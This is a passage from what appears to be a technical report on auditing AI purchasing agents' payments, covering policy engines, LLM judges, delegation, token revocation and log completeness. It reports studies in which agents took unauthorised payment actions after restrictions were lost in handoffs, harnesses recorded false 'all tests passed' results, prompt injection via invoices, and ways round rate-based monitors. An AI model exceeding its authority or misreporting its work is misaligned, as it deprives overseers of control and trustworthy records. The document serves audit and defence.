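Many company rules, such as "do not pay for anything that could look like a personal gift", are less precise than the firm's payment policy. If a language model judges whether a payment breaks this rule, the auditor needs more inputs, such as the exact model, its instructions and its sampling settings, which control how random its answers are.

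*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) offers a useful checklist for replaying recorded decisions made with a model. It tests whether the record contains six things:

- the exact model and its version
- everything the model had in front of it, including descriptions of tools
- the sampling settings, or a known bound on random variation
- what any monitoring system could see
- the permissions and policy in force
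- enough about the surroundings to recreate the situation

The checklist rates a replay as possible, degraded or impossible and lists the missing evidence, without re-running anything. This format would also suit an auditor's report.

Re-running a decision from a complete record may still give a different result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two small models changed their verdicts when asked for the same judgements repeatedly. At temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, the rates were 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At the normal setting, both were above 13%. The study attributes the variation that remains at temperature zero to how providers' computers round numbers and group requests. Both models are old by now and newer ones may be steadier, but a better model would not necessarily remove this variation.

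An LLM judge's verdict can also depend on how a policy is worded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which a DeepSeek model judged an agent's conduct safe in all three runs. When the researchers moved the policy's exception for authorised use to the beginning, without changing its meaning, the verdict reversed. Repeating the run had not revealed this sensitivity to wording. The researchers chose the case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Cedar's tool for comparing policies could rule out such an effect for rules written in code, but there is no equivalent for prose.

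Giving the model smaller questions can limit the damage. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns a written customer-service policy into a fixed chart of steps, such as identifying the customer and checking eligibility. Ordinary code tracks the position in the chart, while a model at temperature zero judges whether the conversation satisfies each condition and cites its evidence.

With this guidance, the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%, averaged across three kinds of customer service. An auditor could see which condition the model considered and check the evidence it cited. A person would still have to judge whether that evidence was good enough, because each step depends on the model's interpretation.

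*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that turns the user's request into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what the request permits. A model may help at this earlier stage, but fixed rules then compare each tool call with the certificate. If Ana wrote "pay the paper supplier's latest invoice", the certificate might permit one payment to S-114 of at most €6,200. An instruction hidden in the invoice could not add another payee, because the certificate comes only from Ana's message.

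Zhu and Wang also require that a certificate can never grant more than the ordinary policy does:

$$P_{\text{session}}(u) \preceq P_{\text{static}}(a)$$

Here $u$ is the user's request, $a$ is the application, and $\preceq$ means "no more permissive than". If the model misreads Ana's request, the agent still cannot exceed its standing permissions, though it may do something within them that she didn't want.

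An auditor with the certificate, the tool call and the policy can therefore repeat the final check exactly. Judging whether the certificate matched Ana's sentence still requires interpretation, and the system performed worst at this. In 306 trials with real models on invented tasks, it completed no unsafe actions, but it wrongly accepted authority at rates of 9% to 27%. All of these cases were drafts that the system never carried out. A stricter version eliminated them but did substantially less useful work.

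### Faithful engines, sound rules and true facts

Re-running the decision on the 10:02 payment and getting *allow* shows that the engine applied the rule it had to the facts it received. The rule could still have been wrong. If somebody at the bank-transfer company had typed 70,000 instead of 7,000, every re-run would repeat the mistake. To catch this, the auditor has to compare the company's rule with the firm's own version 3. Re-running a single decision also can't test whether the daily limit was kept, because that depends on the day's other payments.

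Mohsenzadegan and colleagues provide some evidence of how much reproducible decisions can differ from human judgement. They wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people independently labelled each scenario *allow*, *review* or *deny*, and they agreed on all 150. OPA, Cedar and VeriWeave each matched the human labels in 120 cases and sent the other 30 for human review, although both people had labelled those *allow*. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, matched the labels in 146 cases.

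The researchers wrote policies that were more cautious than the two people were, so the result is not evidence against the engines. But the model came closer to human judgement, even though its verdicts are harder to reproduce. For a payment firm, the extra caution takes up staff time. The researchers argue for more specific rules and for keeping the engine that applies them.

The facts can be false even when the engine and the rule are sound. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that signed statements do not solve this. Suppose a fraudster had persuaded the firm to change S-127's bank details a week earlier. The supplier was on the list and Ana approved the right name and amount, so every re-run with the original inputs would return *allow*. To discover the fraud, the auditor would have to compare the account number in the bank's records with one obtained directly from the supplier.

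## Checking rules that depend on several servers or earlier actions

The agent made a second payment at 10:40 on 4 November, after Ana had approved it, using the card server to pay €6,000 to supplier S-131. This payment and the €6,000 bank transfer at 10:02 were each under the €7,000 limit, and an auditor who re-runs both decisions with their original inputs gets *allow* each time. But together they brought the firm's spending for the day to €12,000, which is €2,000 more than its policy permits.

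Both engines worked correctly, but neither received the daily total as an input. As Zhou and Zhang point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, a valid permission at one boundary between systems does not establish permission at the next. To check the daily limit, the auditor has to add up the amounts $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of all the payments made that day through either server:

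$$a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n \le 10{,}000$$

### Adding up a day's payments

The auditor needs both companies' payment logs, a common order of events, an agreed boundary between one day and the next, and the running total that each decision should have used. For 4 November, they give this result:

| Time | Server | Amount | €7,000 check | Total before | Total after | €10,000 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
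| 10:02 | Bank transfer | €6,000 | Pass | €0 | €6,000 | Pass |
| 10:40 | Card | €6,000 | Pass | €6,000 | €12,000 | Fail |

The logs may need cleaning first, because one payment could appear twice if the harness repeated a request after a broken connection. The firm's policy should also specify whether failed and refunded payments count. *APEX* (2026) describes a system for agents that pay for online services. The system counts only payments that its records list as settled or consumed.

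The payments total €12,000 in either order, so the firm broke the limit regardless of which came first. The order only determines which payment took the firm over. These two were 38 minutes apart, so a clock error of a minute or two would not change their order.

The time zone used to define a day can change the verdict. Suppose the card company's log had shown the payment at 23:30 on 4 November in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is 00:30 on 5 November in Central European Time. The firm would have broken its limit if it counts days in UTC, but not if it counts them in local time. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that limits spending on AI models and avoids this problem by using one fixed time zone for every region.

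Neither payment server logged a running total, because neither applies the daily limit. If the firm had sent the card server a total with the request, the auditor could compare it with the €6,000 in the table. A logged total of €0 would mean the server had applied the rule correctly to an out-of-date figure, and the auditor would have to find out who supplied the figure.

One company may also hand over its log before the other. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) proposes checking as much of a policy as an incomplete log allows, then reducing the policy to the part that remains unchecked. With only the bank-transfer log, the auditor could reduce the daily limit to a simpler rule that the day's card payments must total no more than €4,000. The paper proves the method correct, but the method had not yet been implemented.

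### Sharing one limit between two servers

Stopping the second payment would be better than discovering it afterwards. In APEX, the server adds each new amount to what the agent has already spent that day and blocks the request if the sum exceeds the budget. With two servers, this check can fail when requests arrive together. Each server reads a total of €0, calculates a new total of €6,000, and pays.

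To prevent this, the system has to decide requests one at a time and set the money aside before paying. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that updates the agent's budget before each action.

Muruaga also proves that an agent further down a delegation chain never has more budget left than the agent above it. But the proof covers only a single chain. If the purchasing agent let two other agents use its remaining €10,000, neither would have a larger budget than the purchasing agent, but together they could spend €20,000 unless both drew on a shared counter. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for coordinating agents, solves this by subtracting whatever an agent gives to another from its own allowance. This is still easy to get wrong. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by transferring a negative amount to another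 agent.

The firm could divide its daily limit in the same way, allowing €5,000 through each payment company. The servers would not have to communicate, and the auditor could check each half using only that company's log. But the firm could never make a €6,000 payment through either company, even on a day with no other payments.

Rate limits, such as three payments an hour, need the same evidence, with each payment counting as one. An hourly limit often applies to any 60-minute period rather than to a fixed hour. The parties then don't need to agree on when each hour starts, but small clock errors matter more.

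### Ten identical transfers

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a system (ACP) that takes an agent's recent requests into account. ACP gives each request a risk score. It approves requests that score up to 39, sends those that score 40 to 69 to a person, and denies those that score higher.

To show why history matters, Fernandez sent ten identical transfer requests to ACP and to the policy engine Open Policy Agent (OPA). Each transfer had a basic score of 35. Under the low thresholds Fernandez used for this kind of request, ACP adds 15 points after two matching requests in five minutes, and another 20 after three in one minute. ACP temporarily blocks the agent after three denials in ten minutes.

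| Request | Score | ACP | OPA without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 35 | Approve | Allow |
| 3 | 50 | Send to a person | Allow |
| 4–6 | 70 | Deny | Allow |
| 7–10 | Not calculated | Block | Allow |

OPA allowed all ten because Fernandez tested it in its standard stateless form, which keeps no record of earlier requests. When the caller supplied the number of earlier requests as an input, OPA correctly denied requests once the count reached the limit. Stateless OPA can therefore enforce such a rule, but only if something else keeps the count.

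Fernandez argues that this split is a weakness because nothing in OPA stops two requests from using the same count. This is a fair point, but ACP also needs care. Its published procedure evaluates a request before recording it, and its formal verification assumes atomic updates to the history, meaning that no other request can come in halfway through one.

ACP would not have caught the two payments on 4 November either. It counts requests rather than euros, and each organisation keeps its own ledger, which has no effect on decisions elsewhere. Even within one organisation, ACP counts most requests separately for each combination of agent, action and resource. Fernandez introduced separate counts after finding that eleven harmless reads of public data could raise the score of an unrelated transfer from 50 to 70, changing a referral to a person into a denial. But an agent can avoid immediate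 denial by spreading its requests over many resources.

### Reproducing a decision that depends on history

Fernandez also claims that ACP's decisions are "fully reproducible and externally verifiable" without access to proprietary infrastructure. The evidence is a set of published test sequences. The software produces the same decisions every time when given the same inputs and starting state, and it passed all five multi-step tests.

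This supports the narrower claim that an auditor could re-run the check without the operator's servers but would still need the operator's data. The test sequences come with their full history, but to check the sixth transfer in a real log, an auditor would need every earlier request that affected its score and when it was made, the agent's denials over the previous 24 hours, and the thresholds then in force. If someone had deleted three of the five earlier transfers from the ledger, the re-run would produce a score of 50 instead of 70.

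Rechecking a decision against the complete ledger can also give a different answer from the original check. Fernandez acknowledges that copies of the history on different machines may differ. If the machine that handled the third transfer had not yet received the record of the second, it would have calculated a score of 35 and approved the transfer. An auditor with the full ledger would calculate 50 and might suspect that the engine was faulty.

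The solution is to log the counts the server used for each decision, as well as the events behind them. The auditor can then check separately whether the server applied the rule correctly to its counts and whether those counts were right. ACP's demonstration payment server does part of this logging by recording how it arrived at each score.

### Rules about the order of actions

Some rules depend on what an agent did earlier, even if they set no limit. For example, a rule may forbid sending outside messages after reading confidential data, because an agent with permission to do both could leak the data. *FAVA* (2026) examined public software projects with instruction files for coding agents and found rules about the order of actions in 90% of them, such as not committing code before running the tests.

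*LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, expresses these rules with three operators:

- PREVIOUS: something was true at the last relevant event.
- ONCE: something happened at some earlier point.
- SINCE: something has remained true ever since an earlier event.

The confidentiality rule allows an outside message only if this condition holds:

$$\neg\,\text{ONCE}(\text{read confidential data})$$

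where $\neg$ means "not". SINCE suits approvals, as in "nobody has withdrawn the permission since Ana gave it". LEANGUARD includes a computer-checked proof that its software gives the answer these definitions require for every possible history.

The evidence an auditor needs depends on whether the rule requires an earlier action or forbids one. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a tool that an agent may call only after authenticating. One earlier log entry for the authentication is enough to show that the call complied. Under the confidentiality rule, one earlier entry is enough to show a violation, but showing compliance requires a complete record of what the agent read.

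For Ana's firm, even a violation could be hard to prove. Suppose the document server's log shows that somebody opened a confidential price agreement at 10:15, and the mail provider's log shows that the purchasing agent emailed a supplier at 10:50. Because the firm's agents share a key, the document server's log does not show which agent opened the file. Unless the harness log has a matching entry, the firm cannot tell whether there was a violation.

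Muruaga's system blocks such combinations while the agent is working. It checks each request, together with the agent's earlier actions in the same session, against a list of forbidden combinations. To test the system, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one, as if the model had already been tricked. On AgentDojo, a standard set of attacks on agents, data theft fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four areas tested. The system also lowered performance on legitimate tasks by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings.

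The basic version forbids combining two actions in one session, in either order, so it would also stop an agent from reading a confidential file after sending a harmless email. An extension takes the order into account. Neither version covers an agent that reads the file on Monday and sends the email in a new session on Tuesday.

Rules about combinations also worked well in *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026). The system classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, and did substantially worse without its rules on combinations and undeclared effects. But, as Zhou and Zhang note, these checks work only if one monitor observes both calls. In the firm's case, the document server has the record of the file and the mail provider has the record of the email.

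### Separation of duties

Many firms do not let one person control a whole transaction. Ana's firm might add a rule that whoever puts a supplier on the list may not approve payments to that supplier. To check this, the auditor would match the names in the firm's supplier register with those in the payment company's approval log, then compare the two records.

Agents make this harder. If Ana asks the purchasing agent to add a supplier, the register may list only the agent. When she later approves a payment, the approval log lists Ana, so the records appear to show two parties even though she was behind both actions. The auditor has to trace each action through the delegation chain to a person, and the rule should count an agent's actions as those of the person who asked for them. Otherwise, the firm could argue that Ana and her agent had properly divided the work.

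### When the firm and a server have different rules

A payment company has its own rules as well as the firm's. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, combine such policies by intersection. Each policy $P$ consists of the resources it allows ($R$), those it forbids ($D$) and further conditions ($C$). The combination is

$$P_1 \cap P_2 = \big(R_1 \cap R_2,\; D_1 \cup D_2,\; \text{MostRestrictive}(C_1, C_2)\big)$$

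A request passes only if both policies allow it and neither forbids it, and the stricter limit applies. If the firm allows up to €7,000 for listed suppliers and the bank-transfer company allows up to €5,000 for anyone not under sanctions, together they allow up to €5,000 for listed suppliers who are not under sanctions.

Rajagopalan and Rao prove that adding a policy can never permit something that the existing ones forbid. To preserve this property, they allow no overrides, even in an emergency. In 174 test cases, their system caught every violation and raised no false alarms. These guarantees assume that the enforcement software and the policy store work correctly.

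One gap in the method that matters to an auditor is that a missing policy adds no restrictions. If the firm's policy never reached the bank-transfer server, the combined policy would contain only the company's own rules, and payments to unlisted suppliers would pass. The log should therefore list every policy used in each decision.

Taking the tightest limit also does not account for total spending across the payment companies. If both companies applied the €10,000 daily limit only to their own payments, the firm could spend €20,000 a day.

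Rajagopalan and Rao check rules about order using signed statements that an earlier step has finished. For example, a server could refuse to export data until it receives a signed statement that another service has anonymised the data. This works for required steps, but a statement that one action happened cannot prove that an agent did not take another, such as reading a confidential file.

Policies can also conflict because they use words or numbers differently. Suppose the firm writes its limit as 7,000, meaning euros, while the payment server has a limit of 700,000, in cents. Taking the lower number gives a limit of 7,000 cents, so the server refuses any payment over €70. Zhou and Zhang stress that a restriction must keep its meaning when it passes from one system to another.

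A server rule that is stricter than the firm's can at worst lead to a refused payment, but a looser one can allow a payment that breaks the firm's policy. In that case, the auditor should report a separate verdict for each policy, because the firm may have a claim against the payment company only if the company had agreed to enforce the firm's rule.

### Passing authority from one agent to another

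An agent that passes work to a second agent should not give the second agent more authority than the first has. In Muruaga's system, the infrastructure calculates the overlap between the first agent's permissions and those of the second agent's role, so authority can only narrow at each step. An auditor with a record of every handoff can repeat this calculation.

However, many agents hand over work in ordinary language, and a restriction can get lost. In *MASDRIFT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this leads to unauthorised actions. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some work but reserves certain actions for later approval. In one, agents check pending payments to suppliers and prepare a batch, but may not issue any payment until the user approves. The agents have tools for preparing the batch and for issuing payments. The tasks contain no attacks or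 hidden instructions, so violations arise from the agents' efforts to finish the job.

The researchers compared nine arrangements of agents: a single agent, four networks of two to eight equals, and four teams in which supervisors pass work down to other agents. They used five models and one mixed team, and recorded 90,000 runs with and without defences. These are the averages for the five models without defences:

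| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Networks of equals | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Supervisors, one level | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Supervisors, two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Supervisors, three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Fixed rules identified the unauthorised actions, so these figures do not depend on an AI judge. The deeper teams also had more handoffs and more opportunities to call tools, so depth alone may not explain the increase. But adding agents of equal rank did not have the same effect. A network of eight had as many working agents as the three-level team, and its rate of unauthorised actions was below 1%.

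Restrictions that got lost were usually lost at the first handoff. GPT-5.6 Sol lost the restriction in 44.7% of its runs with several agents, according to an AI judge that the researchers had checked against human judgements, but it rarely went on to break the restriction. When Sol supervised workers that used the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, however, the share of tasks with an unauthorised action rose from 1.0% to 24.9%, which a test of Sol alone would have missed.

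Xu and colleagues tried two defences. The first compared every call with a policy derived from the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions for all the models and for the mixed team, blocked at most 3.5% of necessary calls and changed completion by at most 4.5 percentage points. The second had each agent pass on a policy that it could narrow but not widen. This prevented every unauthorised action, but the agents narrowed the policy so much that it blocked up to 54.5% of necessary calls. Completion fell by up to 36.3 percentage points.

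This gives Ana's auditor a reason to compare each payment with her original request as well as with the instructions the last agent received. It is not strong evidence against Muruaga's approach, in which the infrastructure does the narrowing instead of the agents.

### Withdrawing permission from every server

As the earlier example of a late notice showed, a server can follow its rules and still accept a payment after the agent has lost its permission. How long this continues can differ between servers. If the bank-transfer server checks the agent's token with its authorisation server on every call, it refuses the first call after the agent loses permission. The card server may keep making payments for several minutes if it accepts any unexpired token. The auditor therefore needs a separate cut-off time for each server.

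Checking every call takes time, but accepting any unexpired token without a check can allow actions that are no longer authorised. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes as a possible compromise, though renewing them also causes delays.

The gap matters more for software than for people because an agent can make so many calls. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, puts the maximum number of unauthorised calls at

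$$v \times \text{TTL}$$

where $v$ is the agent's speed and TTL is the token's lifetime. In a simulation of an agent that made 100 calls per time step, a token that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised calls. Checking on use reduced this to 2,400, and sending out notices immediately reduced it to 500. A token that the agent had to renew after 50 calls allowed only 50, however fast the agent was. For payments, a limit on calls is not enough, since 50 payments of €7,000 would come to €350,000. A separate approval for each payment gives the firm better protection.

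An agent may also have exchanged its token for another. *ResidualAuth* (2026) notes that the OAuth standard for this does not require a lasting link between the old token and the new one. Depending on the system, the new token may still work after the old one is withdrawn. An auditor therefore has to find every token that came from the original grant.

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) examines what should happen when several agents delegate to the same one. Suppose the purchasing agent and the travel agent both use one payment agent. If the firm withdraws only the purchasing agent's delegation, the payment agent should keep working for the travel agent. A system that cuts off everything below the withdrawn delegation would unnecessarily stop that work too. A system that covers only one organisation could miss an agent in another organisation that should lose its authority.

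Liu and colleagues draw the delegations as a graph $G$. When someone withdraws a set of delegations $R$, the agents that should lose their authority are

$$\text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus R)$$

A withdrawal should cut off the agents that had a path back to an original source of authority before it and have none afterwards. The software has to consider simultaneous withdrawals together. If the firm withdraws both agents' delegations and the software considers them one at a time, it finds each time that the payment agent still has a path through the other agent, so it cuts off no agents.

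The auditor should repeat the calculation for each permission, because a surviving delegation for travel bookings does not authorise a payment to the paper supplier. Liu and colleagues leave delivering withdrawal notices to other systems, so the auditor must also check when each server received its notice.

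## Testing whether the logs are complete

The logged payments for 4 November came to €12,000, so Ana's firm had broken its daily limit, and no unlogged payment could change that. If the logs for 5 November contain two payments totalling €8,000, a third payment of more than €2,000 would have put the firm over its limit that day. The two log entries are no evidence of whether the firm made one.

A log has *integrity* if its entries have not changed since they were written. It is *complete* if it records every action it should. Signatures and hash chains test integrity, but showing that every payment complied also requires testing completeness.

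### One log, two possible histories

Zhao proves why a log written by the audited party cannot supply that test. Take two possible histories of the same day. In both, the agent makes payments $a$ and $b$ with valid approvals. In history $w_2$ it also makes payment $c$, which nobody approved, and the firm leaves $c$ out of its log. Let $R(w)$ be the records that the auditor reads in history $w$, and let $f$ be the rule that turns records into a verdict. If the auditor has only the firm's log, then

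$$R(w_1) = R(w_2) = \{a, b\}, \quad\text{so}\quad f(R(w_1)) = f(R(w_2)).$$

The claim that every payment had an approval is true in $w_1$ and false in $w_2$. "Undecidable" is the only verdict that is never wrong, because "supported" would be wrong in $w_2$ and "contradicted" would be wrong in $w_1$.

The same reasoning gives the general result that no sound rule can ever return "supported" if a violation could always be added to the history without changing any independent record the auditor reads.

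Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints make no difference, because they cover the same two entries in both histories. A payment server that logs $c$ itself does help, because the auditor's records then differ between the two histories.

Zhao's invented email firm illustrates the problem in a case labelled State E. The agent's log is signed and chained, every check on it passes, and it contains three external emails with attachments. The mail gateway's log contains four from the agent's account. There are three possible explanations:

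- the agent sent the fourth email by a route that its log does not cover
- the log dropped the entry
- a person used the same account

The authorisation server has no grant for the fourth email. If the agent sent it and the grant log is complete, the email broke the policy. If a person sent it, it falls outside the claim, which covers only the agent's emails. The verdict is undecidable because the gateway recorded the shared account but not the program that connected. Checking the signatures again could not settle it, but adding a field to the gateway's log that identifies the sending client could.

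### Entries that disappear by accident

Logs can lose entries by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a policy decision point that saves each decision to a hash chain before it answers the agent. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or cut off the parts the system depends on, then compared the chain with a separate list of the answers clients had received. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, every decision a client had received was in the chain.

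Shaw then switched the database to a faster setting that confirms an entry before it reaches the disk. Crashing the database now lost seven decisions over five runs, at least one in each. All five chains still passed verification, because the lost entries were the newest and the remaining links were intact. The clients' list revealed the loss. Shaw built both the system and the checker and ran everything on one laptop, so the experiment shows that this failure happens but not how often to expect it.

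Common logging software carries similar risks. Shaw notes that Open Policy Agent keeps its decision logs in a memory buffer before sending them and drops the oldest when the buffer is full.

Numbering log entries in sequence can expose some losses. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design in which separate programs record an agent's calls and each channel has its own sequence, so a jump from 16 to 18 reveals a missing entry. A payment server could number the firm's calls in the same way and return the number with each reply. This method can't detect entries lost from the end of the log unless somebody else knows the last number used.

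According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident log can protect earlier entries after an attacker takes control of the machine that runs the agent, but it cannot guarantee that new entries are true.

### What agent software records today

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an outsider can check the records that real harnesses write. It first reviewed the published code of sixteen frameworks, mostly for coding agents, and found none that keeps a record somebody could verify without trusting the harness. Three have an append-only log, but the harness itself writes it, and the other thirteen have nothing of the kind.

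A language model did this reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company also found no such record, and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. Human annotators rechecked a sample of other properties in the audit, but not this one. They agreed with the model in 26 of 33 cases, just short of the 80% threshold the researchers had set in advance, so the paper makes no claims about those properties. The audit covers only frameworks with public code, and a commercial purchasing agent might keep better records.

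The researchers then added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding harness, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

Records also had gaps when nobody interfered. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model requests several at once, SWE-agent rejects the request and prompts the model again, but saves neither the request nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, across 19 runs. SWE-agent had rejected at least 35 of the 37, so nearly all the missing calls were attempts that never ran. An auditor may still care about attempts, for example if an agent tried to pay €9,000 before settling for €6,900.

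Only 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and SWE-agent wrote 31 of them. But a reader could not have identified those 33 from the records alone.

### What readers noticed

Dai and colleagues tested how much a careful reader can detect. They ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, eight of which recreated failures from production systems and six of which came from a standard collection of real software bugs. Each run lasted at most seven minutes. They then took 115 records and made a copy of each with one entry removed, rewritten or added. Three language models and a panel of volunteers read the originals and the copies separately.

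| Reader | Named the fault the agent was fixing | Called altered copies altered | Called originals altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% |

Readers usually understood what had happened but often missed changes to the record. Gemini caught most of the changes but also flagged two in five unaltered records, so an auditor could not rely on its warnings.

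Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude rejected all 14 records with the invented paragraph, because the paragraph mentioned tests whose output wasn't in the record. A missing entry may leave no such inconsistency. Newer models will probably catch more of the alterations that leave traces, but Zhao's proof applies to any reader when an omission leaves none.

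The models also overstated how well supported their evidence was. They labelled 87% to 96% of the passages they cited as supported by something other than the agent's own words, but a mechanical check found such support for 41% to 69%.

### Adding a second writer

A *second writer* is a party that records the same actions as the agent's own log but is outside the control of whoever runs the agent. Dai and colleagues tested a version of this in their sandbox, where programs outside the harness recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed.

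Software then compared this outside account with the harness's record. Anything missing from the record was an omission, and anything found only in the record was an addition or a rewrite. Each record format needed a short rule for splitting it into entries. Some also needed exemptions for text that the harness could legitimately write without sending it to the model.

| Runs | Alterations found | Originals wrongly flagged for additions or rewrites |
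|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses, held-out records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |

The zero in the top row is a more trustworthy false-alarm figure than the one for the held-out records, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions for those records after reading them. With only the exemptions named in advance, the software flagged 37 of the 115 originals, mostly because the harness never sends the last tool output of a run back to the model, which is harmless. The search for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 originals in the top row, but these were SWE-agent records that were in fact missing calls.

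A check that flags nothing might be too lenient. To test for this, the researchers compared 199 originals with the outside account of a different task, and the software flagged all 199.

The researchers also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the outside account, and asked it to add false entries that would pass the check. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because the software checked only whether that sentence appeared somewhere in the outside account. A repaired rule, under which a genuine message can generally support only one entry, caught all 50 attempts in a second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 originals from one harness that the earlier version had passed.

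In the hardest case, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before sending it to the model and writing it in its own record. The record of model traffic therefore contained the false result too. The record of processes still had the test's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. Checking the exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no false alarms in 14 runs without falsification.

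### From the sandbox to the payment servers

Ana's auditor can use the same comparison in both directions, with rules fixed before the records arrive. The detection rates do not apply here, because they come from short programming tasks in which one operator ran everything.

Dai and colleagues also assumed that the sandbox operator was honest and that only the harness might write false records. In the audit, the operator is Ana's firm, whose honesty the auditor has to question. If the firm ran the recording programs itself, it could edit both sets of records, so comparing them would catch a faulty harness but not a dishonest firm. The payment companies' logs do not have this weakness.

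The model provider may hold another copy of the model calls, outside the firm's control. In the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, all 708 stored copies of the calls matched the outside account exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned only 72% and 74% of the calls. The researchers retrieved the 708 copies within 24 hours, but an auditor may arrive months later. The provider's copy would also show only that the model requested a payment, so the payment server or the bank would have to confirm that the payment took place.

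A similar problem could arise with payments if the harness reported a transfer as failed, both to the model and in its own log, when the transfer had gone through. The agent might then pay again. The provider's copy would contain the same false message, but the payment server's log would contain both transfers.

In the GPT-5.5 runs, the recording proxy was the harness's only way out to the network, and no other connection succeeded. The firm's agent, by contrast, may be able to reach many servers, and each payment company sees only the calls to its own. Matching the firm's records is also harder, because the harness and the payment servers use different names, clocks and fields. In the sandbox, both accounts contained the same text, so software could search for identical passages.

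### Reconciling payments in both directions

Zhao explains that an international auditing standard distinguishes *occurrence* (recorded events happened) from *completeness* (every event has a record). Looking up each harness entry in the servers' logs tests occurrence, and looking up each server entry in the harness's log tests completeness.

Suppose the harness logged 40 payments in a month and the two payment servers logged 41 between them. The auditor matches 39. That leaves

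$$40 - 39 = 1 \quad\text{payment only in the harness's log}$$

$$41 - 39 = 2 \quad\text{payments only in the servers' logs.}$$

An auditor who compared only the totals would have looked for one missing payment, but there are three to explain.

Each entry may match only one other. Otherwise two card payments of €4,500 could both match a single harness entry, and the results would not show the duplicate payment, much as the software in *Hearsay* missed the repeated sentences. The auditor should also compare the supplier and the amount in every matched pair, because two entries can share an identifier without recording the same payment.

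| Unmatched payment | Innocent explanations | Serious explanations | Field that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,250, only in the harness's log | The server refused it; the request never arrived; the server dated it in the next month | The harness invented the entry; the server lost or deleted its own | The server's reply and payment number, checked against the bank's reference |
| €1,900, an extra entry at the bank-transfer server | The server logged a retry as a new payment but sent one order to the bank | The supplier received the money twice | A call identifier that stays the same on a retry, and the bank's reference for each order |
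| €2,300, only in the card server's log | An employee used the firm's account; the harness crashed before saving its entry | The agent paid by an unlogged route; somebody deleted the harness's entry | The client identifier, then an outside checkpoint of the harness's log |

The €1,250 entry does not fit Zhao's model, in which the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. The false paragraphs in *Hearsay* show that a harness can write an invented entry, and a firm might have a motive, such as accounting for money that went elsewhere. If the bank has no matching reference, no money moved under that entry, but the auditor still has to find out whether the request failed or was never made.

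For the €1,900 entry, the auditor must check which event each log records, because a list of decisions can differ from a list of actions. In Shaw's tests, the chain contained 287 decisions that no client received, and clients received another 4,548 after the two-second deadline at which the system's own client software would have stopped waiting. An auditor who treated every recorded "allow" as a payment could count payments that never happened.

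In a separate test with that client software, 65 calls were logged twice. The client had stopped waiting for a decision, run the call and logged it as unchecked, while the decision point still logged a decision about the same call, so both entries were accurate. Shaw found the duplicates by giving every request an identifier and matching entries on that instead of on the time.

The €2,300 payment raises the same problem as State E because the card server logs the firm's account, not the agent. If the company can supply the client identifier and it belongs to the purchasing agent, the auditor can report the missing harness entry as a separate finding and look for an approval. A checkpoint may show that the entry existed and somebody removed it. Without a checkpoint, the auditor may be unable to tell a deleted entry from one lost in a crash.

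### Payments that neither side logged

The matched and unmatched entries add up to 42 different payments, so the harness's log contains at most 40 of them, or 95%. Nian and colleagues call this share the action coverage rate. The true figure may be lower, because some payments could be missing from both sets of records.

Statisticians can estimate the size of a population from two incomplete lists by multiplying their lengths and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives

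$$\frac{40 \times 41}{39} \approx 42.05,$$

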